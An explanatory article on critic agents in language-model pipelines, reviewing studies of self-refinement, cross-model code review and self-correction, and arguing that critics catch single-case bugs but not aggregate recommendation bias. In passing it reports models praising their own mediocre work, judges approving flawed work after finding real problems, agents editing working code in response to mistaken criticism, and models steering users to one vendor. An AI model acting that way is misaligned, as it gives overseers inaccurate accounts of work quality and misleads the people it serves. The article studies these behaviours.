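# Critic agents in language-model pipelines: the errors they correct and the recommendation bias they leave in place

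## How a critic step works and the two kinds of error it meets

A critic agent is a language model that reads a draft by another model, or by itself, and reports the faults it finds before a person relies on the result. Language models are programs that produce text, including computer code, in reply to a written instruction (the prompt). Developers call a model an agent when they give it tools and let it work through a task in several steps. A chain of such steps, or of several models, is a pipeline. Adding a critic to a pipeline is easy to try because it takes no new training, only another prompt and another call to a model.

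Developers add critics mostly to remove mistakes, but drafts can also contain bias. A model may steer people towards one company's service or one website without good reason, and may do so with nearly everyone who asks. A critic designed to remove mistakes may or may not remove this bias.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a small firm asks a coding agent for a script that emails every customer an invoice on the last day of the month. The firm does not name an email provider, and four companies, A to D, would deliver the invoices equally well at the same price. The agent writes a script that stops one customer before the end of the list, so the last customer never gets an invoice. The script sends its mail through company A.

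The model that wrote this script is the generator. A critic reads the firm's request and the script, then writes a critique explaining that the loop over customers stops one customer early and should cover the whole list. The reviser, which may be the generator, the critic or a third model, corrects the script. The critic reads the new version, and a stopping rule determines whether to repeat the process or deliver the script.

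Two papers from 2023 stand at the start of this line of work. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had a single model do all three jobs under three different prompts. Write x for the task, yₜ for the draft after t revisions, fₜ for the critique of that draft and M for the model. Then each round has two steps:

fₜ = M(critique prompt, x, yₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = M(revision prompt, x, y₀, f₀, …, yₜ, fₜ)

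The model uses only the task and the latest draft to write its critique, but it uses the whole history to revise, so that it can avoid repeating old mistakes. The loop ran for at most four rounds and ended sooner if the output met the task's criterion, which the model could signal in its feedback.

The critique prompt asked for comments that name a passage and propose a change to it, such as "The loop ends one short; extend it to the full list" rather than "make this script more reliable." Specific comments matter more for some tasks than for others. When Madaan and colleagues replaced them with generic ones, ChatGPT's score at rewriting text to reverse its sentiment fell from 43.2 to 31.2, and with no feedback it fell to zero. Its score at speeding up code fell much less, from 27.5 to 26.0 with generic comments and 24.8 with no feedback, so part of the apparent benefit of criticism can come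 from letting a model try again.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes agents that retry a task after failing. An evaluator scores each attempt, a second model turns the score into written advice, and the generator reads the latest few pieces of advice on its next try. The cycle repeats until the evaluator judges the work correct.

### Who may rewrite, and on what evidence

Jules, Google's coding agent, separates criticism from rewriting. *Meet Jules’ sharpest critic and most valuable ally* (Korevec, Hassen and Zhang, 2025) describes a critic that reads a proposed code change and its description, flags problems and returns the change to Jules. Jules revises it, and the critic can keep flagging problems until it finds none.

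By contrast, the reviewer in another design changes the draft directly. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a model a programming problem and a draft solution, and had it return the original program if that was correct or an improved version if not. The model acted as both critic and reviser, and it produced no written critique.

Outside software, Microsoft has put a critic into Researcher, an agent that compiles reports from the web and from a user's work files. OpenAI's GPT writes the report and Anthropic's Claude gives it a second pass, according to Microsoft. The staff member who posts as gauravanand (2026), in *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, lists what the reviewer attends to: the reliability of the sources, the completeness of the report, and whether each key claim has evidence behind it. The reviewer then generates an enhanced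 report, supposedly "without turning the reviewer into a second author". (How far a model can rewrite a report without becoming its author is open to question.)

The critic's powers affect what can go wrong. If it can only comment, anything it doesn't list will probably stay in the script. If it can rewrite the script, it can replace company A with company B, or fix a loop, without mentioning the change. It can also break a working script. Xiang and colleagues saw both repairs and breakages, in proportions that depended on which model wrote the script and which reviewed it.

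Stopping rules vary just as much. *Adversarial Review* (2026) sets an unusually strict one. A reviewer and a second critic exchange text while the code stays fixed, and the work proceeds only if the reviewer finds no flaws on its first pass and the critic immediately agrees. If they need any further discussion, the main agent edits the code and a new review begins. Any rule of this kind, strict or lax, ends the loop when the critics have no more objections, which happens both when the draft is right and when its fault is one they don't look for.

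In self-critique, the model that wrote the draft also judges it. In an account Anthropic published in March 2026, an engineer reported that agents tended to praise their own work even where a person would have called it mediocre. Using a separate agent as the judge did not remove the leniency, since the judge was also a language model, but the engineer found it much easier to make a separate judge sceptical than to make a generator critical of itself. This still took several rounds of tuning. Early versions of the judge would find a real problem, then reason their way to approving the work anyway. The account describes one engineer's experience with Claude models and does not include a count of how often this happened, but it gives a practical reason for the popularity of separate critics.

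Using a different critic does not by itself provide new evidence. Review is *unaided* when the critic has only the task and the draft to read, whether the draft is its own or another model's. Xiang and colleagues told their reviewers not to run the code, and the first version of the Jules critic made a single pass without tools. An *outside check* adds evidence other than a model's opinion, such as the result of a test run or a message from the compiler, the program that translates code into a form the machine can execute. Anthropic's evaluator opened the finished application in a browser and clicked through it as a user would. It then graded the work against several criteria and sent it back with detailed feedback if any grade fell below the threshold. The grades were still a model's opinion, but the evaluator could observe directly whether a button worked.

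A model can also review its own work using test results, as the generator did in Shinn and colleagues' programming tasks. The model also wrote those tests, which makes them a weaker outside check, because a model that misreads the task may repeat the same misreading in its tests.

An outside check of the invoice script takes a minute and doesn't depend on any model's judgment of the code. When the script is run on a list of three customers, it sends only two emails, so it has an error. In the same test, the corrected script sends three, whether the mail goes through company A, B, C or D.

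### How common critic steps are

*Designing LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering Tasks* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined the designs described in 106 papers on systems of cooperating agents for software work. Code generation was the largest group, with 49 papers. In 19 of those (38.8%), an agent reviewed its own output or actions, which the paper calls self-reflection. In nine (18.4%), another agent did the reviewing. Across all 106 papers, 36 used self-reflection, 14 used review by another agent, and five used review by people. One system can use several patterns, so these counts can't be added to get a total for all kinds of critic. Self-reflection is also a broad category that includes agents that rethink a failed action as well as agents that reread a draft.

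The survey counts research designs, and its literature search mostly stopped in November 2024. Adoption in industry is harder to pin down. Rasheed, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation*, reviewed 114 academic and industry studies that run into 2025 and still placed practical adoption at an early stage. Since then the large vendors have shipped critics to their customers, and Google has moved criticism to an earlier point in the work. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) describes a second agent that critiques and refines those of Jules's plans that go ahead without human approval, before Jules runs any code, and gives a 9.5% reduction in task failure rates. (A plan is also where an agent might well settle which email company to use.)

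Designers use critic steps mostly to get correct code. Of the 19 code-generation papers with self-reflection, 13 gave better code as a reason for their design, and 47 of the 49 code-generation papers attended to correctness. Cai and colleagues sorted the qualities that designers cared about under eight headings from an international software standard, such as reliability, security and maintainability. None of the headings concerns even-handedness between suppliers. A software quality standard is unlikely to have such a heading, so its absence doesn't prove that no designer thought about the issue, but it fits the general picture of critics as a tool against bugs.

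### Two faults in one script

The skipped customer is a **single-case error**, a fault that one output is enough to demonstrate. Anyone can find the missing invoice by running the script once or reading the loop. The examples Korevec and colleagues give for the Jules critic are all of this kind: logic that passes the tests but fails on unseen inputs, a change that silently drops a required field, and an algorithm that is needlessly slow. So are the faults Xiang and colleagues told their reviewers to look for: bugs, incorrect logic, missing edge cases and inefficiencies. That list covers the skipped customer but not the use of company A.

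The critic is right to accept company A in this one script, because company A delivers the mail. But suppose a hundred firms set the same task and all hundred scripts use company A. If the model were picking evenly among the four companies, A would appear in a given script one time in four, in five scripts running about once in a thousand tries, and in twenty running about once in a trillion. The skipped customer is an error in one output for one task, but the bias towards company A lies in the probabilities with which the model picks among the four. A single script is one draw from those probabilities, so a reader can learn almost nothing about them from it.

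A **behavioural bias** is a repeatable tilt in a model's choices caused by something that should not matter, such as a brand name. It is an **aggregate bias** if each output is acceptable on its own and the tilt shows only across many outputs.

The hundred scripts show that the model does not choose at random, which nobody asked it to do, but they do not yet establish a bias in this sense. A human programmer who always uses the same email service may simply know it well and make fewer mistakes with it, and the model's habit could have an equally good reason. Calling a strong preference a bias requires a standard of comparison. One possible standard is an even split among equally good companies, but it is harsh because it counts every harmless habit as a bias. Market share seems worse, because it makes popularity part of the definition of fairness. A more direct standard keeps each company's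 price, features and documentation fixed and swaps only the names. If the choice then follows the name, the name caused it.

Amplifying's *Email Tools*, a benchmark from a company that sells to tool vendors, found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, chose the email company Resend in 62.7% of 102 responses across four types of project. Home-made solutions came next, at 21.6%. Resend is a strong default, but we can't tell from the count alone whether it deserves to be.

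Some biased choices can be detected in a single case. Suppose the firm had written that customer data must stay in the European Union, and that company A stores its data elsewhere while company B complies. A critic that knows where the companies keep their data can then flag company A as a breach of the instructions from a single script, as it would flag the skipped customer. Review can correct this error without anyone suspecting a bias, but the bias remains, and the next firm, which has no such requirement, gets company A again. It is also unclear from one script why the model chose company A. The model may have favoured a familiar name, or it may have had the wrong facts about where company A keeps its data.

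Many cases fall between a plain breach and a harmless default. If company A charged two euros a month more than its rivals and offered nothing extra, a reviewer might reasonably let the recommendation pass in any one script, but ten thousand firms that followed it would together overpay by 240,000 euros a year.

People who have seen many outputs can sometimes describe a pattern across them so that a critic can catch it in a single output. An Anthropic engineer did this for web design. A page with purple gradients over white cards has nothing wrong with it, and is recognizable as a model's work only because models produce so many like it. The engineer listed that pattern in the evaluator's criteria as grounds for failure, so the evaluator could mark down a single page for it. But the criteria also included a phrase about the best designs being "museum quality", which pushed the pages towards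 one particular look, an effect the engineer had not fully anticipated.

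## What a review pass does to code

Critics are meant to catch faults like the skipped customer in the invoice script, and programming problems with hidden tests show how often they do. Xiang and colleagues gave two models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex GPT-5.5, 116 such problems and tried every arrangement of the two as generator and reviewer. Codex's programs improved a great deal after Claude reviewed them, but Claude's programs got worse after review by Codex.

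### Six arrangements on the same problems

Xiang and colleagues took their problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that collects new problems from programming contests. They left out the easy ones and used only problems published after both models' training cutoffs, so neither model could have memorised the solutions. Each model first wrote a draft solution to every problem alone, then reviewed its own drafts and the other model's without running any code, and returned a final program for each. Both models had the same prompts and a "high" reasoning setting, and the researchers scored the drafts and final programs with the benchmark's hidden tests.

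| Generator | Reviewer | Problems solved | Fixes | Regressions | Cost per problem | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | none | 106 (91.4%) | – | – | $0.226 | 86.2 s |
| Codex | none | 83 (71.6%) | – | – | $0.190 | 38.5 s |
| Codex | Claude | 104 (89.7%) | 26 | 5 | $0.443 | 112.4 s |
| Codex | Codex | 98 (84.5%) | 21 | 6 | $0.312 | 67.9 s |
| Claude | Claude | 106 (91.4%) | 3 | 3 | $0.389 | 135.8 s |
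| Claude | Codex | 96 (82.8%) | 3 | 13 | $0.382 | 118.0 s |

Claude repaired 26 of Codex's 33 failed programs and broke 5 of the 83 that worked. Codex repaired 3 of Claude's 10 failed programs and broke 13 of the 106 that worked.

Xiang and colleagues read some of the changes by hand. In one helpful review, Codex restored values that its own draft had wrongly deleted from a data structure and left the rest of the program alone. In a harmful one, Codex replaced Claude's working method for finding the median of a moving window of numbers with one that failed the tests. In another harmful review, Codex deleted a small guard for an edge case from its own program. One of Claude's 26 fixes only removed the formatting marks around a program so that the evaluator could read it. The researchers suspect that reviewers do harm when they rewrite a program instead of editing it, but they didn't count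 rewrites, so the idea rests on a few cases.

Claude's review of a Codex draft added about 25 cents and 74 seconds per problem, and Codex's review of its own draft added 12 cents and 29 seconds. Each additional problem solved, net of regressions, cost roughly $1.40 with Claude's review and $0.95 with Codex's.

Claude alone, shown in the first row of the table, solved two more problems than Codex and Claude together, at about half the cost. In LeadDev's *Your AI-coding agents might need an org chart* (2026), Xiang compares the useful pairing to a principal engineer checking a junior colleague's work: "You always want a more capable model to review your work." This arrangement makes sense among people because senior engineers can usually read a junior's code much faster than they could write it. But Claude's review of a Codex draft was only 12 seconds faster than solving the problem from scratch,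 and it cost slightly more (25 cents against 23).

### Could the changes be luck?

With 116 problems, two pass rates will differ somewhat by chance. Xiang and colleagues checked the difference they found with McNemar's test, which suits pass-or-fail results for the same items under two conditions.

Take Codex's drafts with and without Claude's review. On 78 problems the program passed both times, and on seven it failed both times. These 85 problems give no hint as to which condition is better, so the test drops them. The other 31 changed: 26 from fail to pass and five from pass to fail. If review were as likely to break a program as to repair one, each of the 31 changes would be like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is then the probability of a split at least as lopsided as 26 to 5, in either direction:

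p = 2 × P(X ≤ 5), where X counts the heads in 31 tosses

p = 2 × 206,368 / 2³¹ ≈ 0.0002

When Codex reviewed Claude's drafts, the results changed on 16 problems, three for the better and 13 for the worse. If a change were equally likely to go either way, this would be like tossing a fair coin 16 times. Of the 65,536 possible sequences of tosses, 697 have three heads or fewer, so the two-sided p-value is 2 × 697 / 65,536 ≈ 0.021. When Claude reviewed its own drafts, there were three fixes and three regressions, which gives p = 1.

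Making many comparisons will produce a few small p-values by chance, so the p-values here are adjusted for the number of pairs of conditions compared. The adjusted p-value is 0.001 for the benefit of Claude's review and 0.046 for the harm from Codex's review. The evidence for harm is weaker, since one fewer regression would have raised its adjusted p-value above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper recommends having Claude review Codex's work, not the reverse. But the difference between those two arrangements was not statistically significant when they were compared directly (adjusted p = 0.144). The evidence for the recommendation comes from comparing each arrangement with its own generator working alone. It also comes from only one pair of models, and both companies have since released newer ones.

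### What the reviewer takes from the draft

Claude can solve 106 of the problems without a draft, so Codex's drafts may not contribute to its success when it reviews them. A strong reviewer could ignore the draft, solve the problem from scratch and return its own answer, which would look like a successful correction.

Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, designed an experiment to separate these possibilities. They measured accuracy under four conditions:

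- x₁: the generator answers alone.
- x₂: the reviewer receives the question and the generator's draft, with a request to review and improve it.
- x₃: the reviewer answers alone, from the same prompt the generator had.
- x₄: the reviewer receives the same review prompt as in x₂, but with a **null draft**, a correctly formatted draft with nothing useful in it.

For code, the null draft was a Python stub: a function or main program that did nothing, with a comment explaining that it had no connection with the task. For multiple-choice questions it was two vacuous reasons followed by an arbitrary letter. The total gain from review then splits into three parts:

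x₂ − x₁ = (x₃ − x₁) + (x₄ − x₃) + (x₂ − x₄)

total gain = re-solving + scaffold + content

The equation is true of any four numbers because x₃ and x₄ cancel out. It is useful because of what each bracket measures. Re-solving is the difference in skill between the two models when both answer directly. Scaffold is what the reviewer gains from the review prompt and an empty template. Content is what the reviewer gains or loses from the words and code in the real draft.

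Ning and colleagues tested two pairs of models, first with the stronger model as reviewer and then with the roles swapped. In the first arrangement, GPT-5-mini reviewed Gemini Flash Lite's output, and Gemini Flash reviewed GPT-4o-mini's. The table gives accuracy in per cent and effects in percentage points for GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions, and for 1,054 LiveCodeBench problems.

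| Task | Generator → reviewer | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | Re-solving | Scaffold | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | Flash Lite → GPT-5-mini | 61.6 | 79.3 | 76.3 | 74.7 | +14.6 | −1.5 | +4.5 |
| Science questions | GPT-4o-mini → Flash | 33.3 | 87.4 | 89.9 | 90.4 | +56.6 | +0.5 | −3.0 |
| Code | Flash Lite → GPT-5-mini | 50.6 | 83.9 | 61.1 | 87.0 | +10.5 | +25.9 | −3.1 |
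| Code | GPT-4o-mini → Flash | 28.5 | 78.1 | 43.1 | 86.0 | +14.6 | +42.9 | −7.9 |
| Code, roles swapped | GPT-5-mini → Flash Lite | 59.5 | 64.6 | 52.2 | 61.4 | −7.3 | +9.2 | +3.2 |
| Code, roles swapped | Flash → GPT-4o-mini | 43.7 | 51.6 | 28.2 | 26.5 | −15.6 | −1.7 | +25.1 |

On the science questions, review by Gemini Flash raised the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini's answers from 33.3% to 87.4%, but Gemini Flash scored 89.9% with no draft. The whole gain of 54 points is what one would expect from giving Gemini Flash the questions directly, and the content effect of −3.0 is small enough to be chance. The pattern was the same on 451 harder questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, where Gemini Flash scored 37.5% as a reviewer and 41.7% alone.

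On code, by contrast, the total gain for Flash Lite and GPT-5-mini was 10.5 + 25.9 − 3.1 = 33.3 points, and most of it came with the empty stub. The effect was even larger for Gemini Flash, which solved 43.1% of the problems when asked directly and 86.0% when given a stub to "review". A stub contains no algorithm, so Gemini Flash must have been able to solve about twice as many of these problems as it did when asked directly.

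Ning and colleagues think the stub turns the job into completing a submission, so the model fills in the missing parts, handles input and output properly and delivers a program that runs. To check whether the stub helped only by naming the required function, they tried a generic stub, which did almost as well (85.1%, compared with 86.4%). However, they did not separate the stub from the wording around it, and only the review prompt told the model to look carefully for errors. A better direct prompt might raise x₃, which would move points from scaffold to re-solving without changing the total.

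The content effect doesn't have this problem, since x₂ and x₄ share one prompt and differ only in the draft. On code it was negative for both pairs, meaning the reviewers did better with an empty stub than with a weak model's real draft. GPT-5-mini solved 43 problems only with the real draft and 76 only with the stub. For Gemini Flash the counts were 44 and 127. An approximate form of McNemar's test, suitable for counts this large, gives (|43 − 76| − 1)² / (43 + 76) = 8.6 for GPT-5-mini, or p = 0.003. Some of these changes are noise, because every review was a fresh call to the model, but noise would add equally to both counts.

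The likely cause is anchoring. A draft program already reflects choices about how to read the input, divide the work into functions and structure the data, and a reviewer that starts from the draft tends to keep those choices. In a case Ning and colleagues examined, the reviewer kept a weak draft's brittle input parsing, and its program failed as a result. For the pair whose results they broke down by difficulty, the harm grew from 0.6 points on easy problems to 3.4 on medium and 5.1 on hard ones. Anchoring could explain this increase, since weak drafts for hard problems are more likely to have a faulty structure, but the reviewer could also be overlooking more errors in hard programs.

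In the invoice script, using company A is also an implementation choice. A reviewer that builds on the draft would presumably keep that choice along with everything else, but Ning and colleagues measured only whether programs passed their tests.

A good draft helped when the roles were swapped and the weaker model reviewed the stronger model's work. GPT-4o-mini solved 51.6% of the code problems when given Gemini Flash's draft, compared with 26.5% when given an empty stub. The weaker reviewers also improved the stronger models' code, by 5.1 and 7.9 points, but they did not improve the stronger models' answers to the science questions. GPT-4o-mini's review reduced Gemini Flash's science score from 89.9% to 57.6%, which was still far above the 34.3% GPT-4o-mini scored alone.

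Part of this method works on the results for Claude and Codex. Xiang and colleagues had no null draft, so scaffold and content can't be told apart, but their solo runs give the re-solving effect:

| Generator → reviewer | Change in problems solved | Re-solving | Review prompt and draft together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex → Claude | +21 | +23 | −2 |
| Claude → Codex | −10 | −23 | +13 |
| Codex → Codex | +15 | 0 | +15 |
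| Claude → Claude | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Claude's review improved Codex's drafts by slightly less than the difference in skill between the two models. When Codex reviewed Claude's drafts, the resulting code was better than what Codex wrote alone but worse than the original drafts.

Codex's gain of 15 from self-review must have come from seeing its draft again or from being asked to check it. The reviewer is no more skilled than the generator, and a blind second attempt by the same model should break about as many programs as it repairs. Xiang and colleagues suggest that Codex leaves errors in its first draft that it can recognise, whereas Claude, which spends more than twice as long on a draft, has already dealt with most of its own. But self-review doesn't always help a model that has room to improve. In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 77% of 105 LiveCodeBench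 problems alone, and still 77% after criticising and revising its own work.

### Reviewing instead of planning

A stronger reasoning model could also help before drafting, by writing a plan for another model to follow. *Review Beats Planning* (Miller, 2026) compared planning before the draft with reviewing after it, using two fairly small open models, the code specialist Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and the general reasoning model Qwen3-32B. It tested them on HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python problems with detailed descriptions.

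The coder alone solved 78.0% of the problems. With a plan from Qwen3, it solved slightly fewer, 75.6%. The score rose to 87.8% when the coder wrote its program first, Qwen3 listed the bugs, and the coder fixed them. It reached 90.2% when the coder could also run its program on the examples given in the problem and retry after a failure.

Miller looked at 15 problems that the coder had solved alone but failed when given a plan. In seven, the plan suggested a library function, and the coder used it without importing the library. In five, the coder introduced bugs while translating a sound plan into code. In another, the planner corrected a deliberately misspelled variable name, so the finished function no longer matched what the tests expected. Miller argues that a bug report is easier to act on than a general suggestion because it refers to existing code. The coder also gets to build the program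 in its own way first.

This is good evidence against one kind of plan, but weaker evidence that combining the two models produced the gain. Qwen3 alone solved 84.1% of the problems, which accounts for 6.1 of the 9.8 points gained by review. Miller also turned Qwen3's reasoning mode off for that solo run but on for the reviews. With reasoning on, Qwen3 alone might have matched the pair, but Miller did not test this.

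The benefit was also much smaller on MBPP+, whose 378 problems typically have a one-line description and a single example. Review raised the coder's score there from 67.5% to 69.8%. Miller attributes the difference to the vague descriptions, which force a reviewer to guess what the program should do, so it may miss real bugs and object to correct code. Having Qwen3 write a fuller specification before its review made no difference on MBPP+. The invoice request is similarly vague about email companies, so a reviewer can check the loop in detail but has no basis for checking the choice of company A.

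### The power to rewrite

Miller's reviewer could only report bugs, and the coder changed its program only if the reviewer had found some. In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, the reviewers had to return a complete program every time, even if they had nothing to correct. Xiang's team suspects that this requirement contributed to Codex's 13 regressions, and proposes a prompt that makes the reviewer decide, before writing any code, whether to intervene.

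CriticGPT, an early critic from OpenAI, could comment on code but not change it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained this relative of GPT-4 to write comments for the people who graded ChatGPT's answers. To get training examples with known errors, they paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in programs that ChatGPT had written, describe each bug as a code reviewer would, and rank several critiques of the altered program. They then trained a second model to predict these rankings, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that this model scored highly.

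On programs with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also found more of the planted bugs than the contractors did, though they had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around fifty minutes on each program. Outside code, when CriticGPT objected to an answer that one grader had marked "flawless", another grader who saw the objection agreed in 24% of cases that the answer had a substantial problem. Graders who rechecked such answers without a critique marked them down 6% of the time.

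CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and raised trivial objections much more often than people did. McAleese and colleagues found that they could adjust how many claims the critic made, but that making more claims caught more real bugs and also produced more false reports. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments, and often deleted some, achieved the best compromise, catching about as many bugs as the critic alone with fewer false alarms. The researchers did not measure whether ChatGPT's code improved as a result.

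An automatic pipeline has no person to delete false complaints, and many generators act on them too readily. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) describes coding agents that received mistaken criticism of working code. Depending on the model, they edited the source files after 56% to 80% of these complaints, and some of the edits broke the code. When the agents first had to record what they had tested, the range fell to 23% to 50%, because an agent with such a record could ask for a failing example instead of editing. One model's task completion rate rose from 55% to 70%. A critic that can only comment is therefore safer than one that rewrites only if the reviser can disagree with it.

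Current models also sometimes break correct code when they edit it. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, had six models judge short Python and Java programs and propose a corrected version of any they rejected. When the program contained a bug, 93.1% of the proposed corrections passed its tests. The models also proposed 406 corrections to programs labelled correct, and 71 of these (17.5%) failed the tests or would not run. Some of the programs labelled correct turned out to have real defects. Excluding them raises the share of harmful edits to 28.9%, but only 121 edits remain, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 44%.

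A coding agent working alone can also break correct code if it doesn't detect that it has finished. According to *Termination Lag* (2026), a median of 35% to 60% of an agent's steps on a task it solves come after its first correct version. Most of these steps are checking and exploring, but occasionally the agent makes another edit that breaks the solution.

### When the extra call pays

These results fit a simple sum. Let a be the share of drafts that are already right, f the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer fixes, and r the share of right drafts that it breaks. Then:

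change in pass rate = (1 − a) × f − a × r

A decent reviewer can be useless when the generator is good, because few drafts need fixing. Codex's drafts had 2.5 right programs for every wrong one. Claude's had 10.6, so each percentage point on the regression rate cancelled more than ten points on the fix rate. If Codex had reviewed Claude's drafts as well as it reviewed its own, fixing 64% of the wrong ones and breaking 7% of the right ones, it would have made about six fixes and eight regressions, a slight net loss.

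The fix rate probably falls as drafts improve. Farrag's reviewers repaired nearly all the bugs they identified, but those were planted bugs in short programs. Codex repaired only three of the ten programs that Claude, a strong model, got wrong. The reviewer's skill matters a great deal when the errors are ones a strong model has made. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) similarly reports that, for much smaller models that could see the results of running their code, the gain depended more on the model doing the repairs than on the model that wrote the draft. The repair loop also had to stop early to avoid regressions.

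A review can raise the pass rate and still be a worse use of money than asking the generator for several drafts and keeping the best. In *Adversarial Review*, adding a single reviewer left the share of the 105 problems solved at 77%, while the full protocol of a reviewer, a critic of the review and repeated edits raised it to 87%. But the full protocol could use many more calls than the single reviewer, and Qiu and Gill did not test how many problems Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have solved if it had used those calls to write new drafts.

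*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) compared self-refinement and a separate reviewer agent with best-of-n sampling, which generates several programs and keeps the one that an automatic ranking puts first. The tests used Claude Opus 5.5 and three open models, and each method had the same number of calls per problem. With four calls each, self-refinement produced significantly more correct code than sampling in one of 15 comparisons and significantly less in two. The reviewer agent also did significantly better than sampling in one comparison and significantly worse in two. On contest problems published after all four models' training cutoffs, neither self-refinement nor the reviewer agent differed reliably from a single unreviewed draft.

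The margin of error on those comparisons was about six points, so Kadam's experiment could have missed a small benefit, but probably not a gain as large as the 18 points from Claude's review of Codex. The results probably differ because Kadam ran each method on one model at a time, so no weak generator had a more skilled model to correct its code. Codex's gain of almost 13 points from reviewing itself is harder to reconcile with Kadam's results, and may reflect faults peculiar to that model's first drafts. Xiang and colleagues compared self-review with a single draft. It would have been fairer to compare it with two Codex drafts and a way of choosing between them, which would have taken about as much computation.

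## Checking reasoning for logical consistency

Nobody can run a written argument the way they would run a program. But its statements can contradict one another, and a critic can find a contradiction with nothing but the text. Suppose the coding agent sends the firm this note about its invoices:

> The firm sends 1,200 invoices a month. It could run its own mail server or use company A. Company A's basic plan covers 1,000 emails a month and its standard plan covers 5,000, and both cost less than a server. The basic plan will cover every invoice, so the firm should take it.

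The last sentence conflicts with the first and third, because 1,200 is more than 1,000. A critic can find this conflict without knowing anything about company A, since the conclusion doesn't follow from the figures whether or not they are correct.

To correct the note, the critic has to notice that something is wrong and locate the fault in the claim about the basic plan, and the reviser then has to recommend the standard plan. Any of these three steps can fail. The critic may approve the note or object to a sound sentence, and the reviser may acknowledge a good objection and still recommend the basic plan.

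### Gains that came from the answer key

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that some well-known gains from self-correction had depended on access to the correct answers. In the experiments they re-examined, including Shinn and colleagues' work on question answering, the loop stopped as soon as the model's answer matched the answer key. The model therefore revised only wrong answers and had no chance to change a right answer to a wrong one.

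Huang and colleagues ran the loop with and without the answer key on school maths problems (the GSM8K benchmark) and multiple-choice common-sense questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Test | No review | Review stopped by the key | Unaided, one round | Unaided, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Maths | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | Common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
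| GPT-4 | Maths | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | Common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

The common-sense questions have five options, so guessing at random after each rejection, without repeating a rejected answer, would have raised GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9% in two tries. With an answer key to identify its wrong answers, GPT-3.5 did only slightly better than that. Without the key, its score fell by almost half, probably because the request to look for problems led the model to replace right answers with other plausible ones.

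Huang and colleagues also objected to two kinds of unfair comparison. The first compares a method that uses several responses with a single answer. A debate among three copies of GPT-3.5 scored 83.0% on the maths problems after nine responses, but taking the most common of nine independent answers scored 88.2%. The second gives the reviewer better instructions than the generator. On a writing task where Madaan and colleagues had reported gains from self-correction, Huang and colleagues put the reviewer's fuller instructions into the first prompt. The first draft then scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

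### Finding a mistake and fixing it

Huang and colleagues blamed the failures on poor judgement: the models couldn't tell whether their reasoning was correct. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested this by separating the search for a mistake from its repair. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle, and labelled the first faulty step in each. In one solution, the model was sorting four words alphabetically and left out "hypochlorite" at the fourth step. (The word reappeared in the final answer, which was correct.)

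People without special training agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were. The best model, GPT-4, identified the exact step containing the mistake, or correctly reported no mistake, in 52.9% of cases. It was better at detecting that a solution was wrong than at locating the mistake. On word sorting, it scored 85 out of 100 at distinguishing solutions with wrong answers from those with right ones, though labeling every solution wrong would have scored 78. It located the mistake on that task only 44% of the time.

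Tyen and colleagues told a model where the mistake was and had it go back to that step. Accuracy rose on all five kinds of puzzle, with little harm to answers that were already right. A small classifier they trained on different puzzles also located mistakes better than a prompted large model, so training can supply at least some of the missing skill at finding mistakes.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of this early work, found no successful self-correction from prompting alone on general tasks, but noted that a few tasks are exceptionally well suited to it.

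### What reasoning models changed

Newer reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and often break off to reconsider a step. This has made them much better at noticing their own mistakes. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same mistake either in a model's own unfinished answer or in the user's message. Suppose the question is 1 + 1 and the model's answer already begins "The answer is 3." A model may simply stop there, yet correct the same sentence when it comes from the user. Tsui calls the difference a blind spot:

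blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the mistake is the model's) / (accuracy when it is the user's)

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training, but was small and sometimes negative in reasoning models. The likely cause is the training data. In typical collections of example answers, the median example contains no words like "wait" or "however" that mark a change of mind. In two collections written by reasoning models, the median example contained 30 and 170 such words. Adding "Wait" after the planted mistake removed 89.3% of the blind spot.

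A critic step should avoid much of this problem in any model, since the critic receives the draft as input rather than as its own unfinished answer. But tests with planted mistakes exaggerate the benefit. When Tsui also took real mistakes that models had made and failed to correct, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%.

A critic also has less to correct when the model corrects itself while drafting. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 correction methods on a benchmark called CorrectBench. Most methods raised average accuracy, but they added little for DeepSeek-V3, which the paper classes as a reasoning model, and made it slower. The largest average gain, 22 points from Self-Refine on graduate-level science questions, is somewhat suspect. Without review, the models averaged 18.6% on those questions, below the 25% expected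 from guessing among four options, so something was probably wrong with the first prompt or the scoring.

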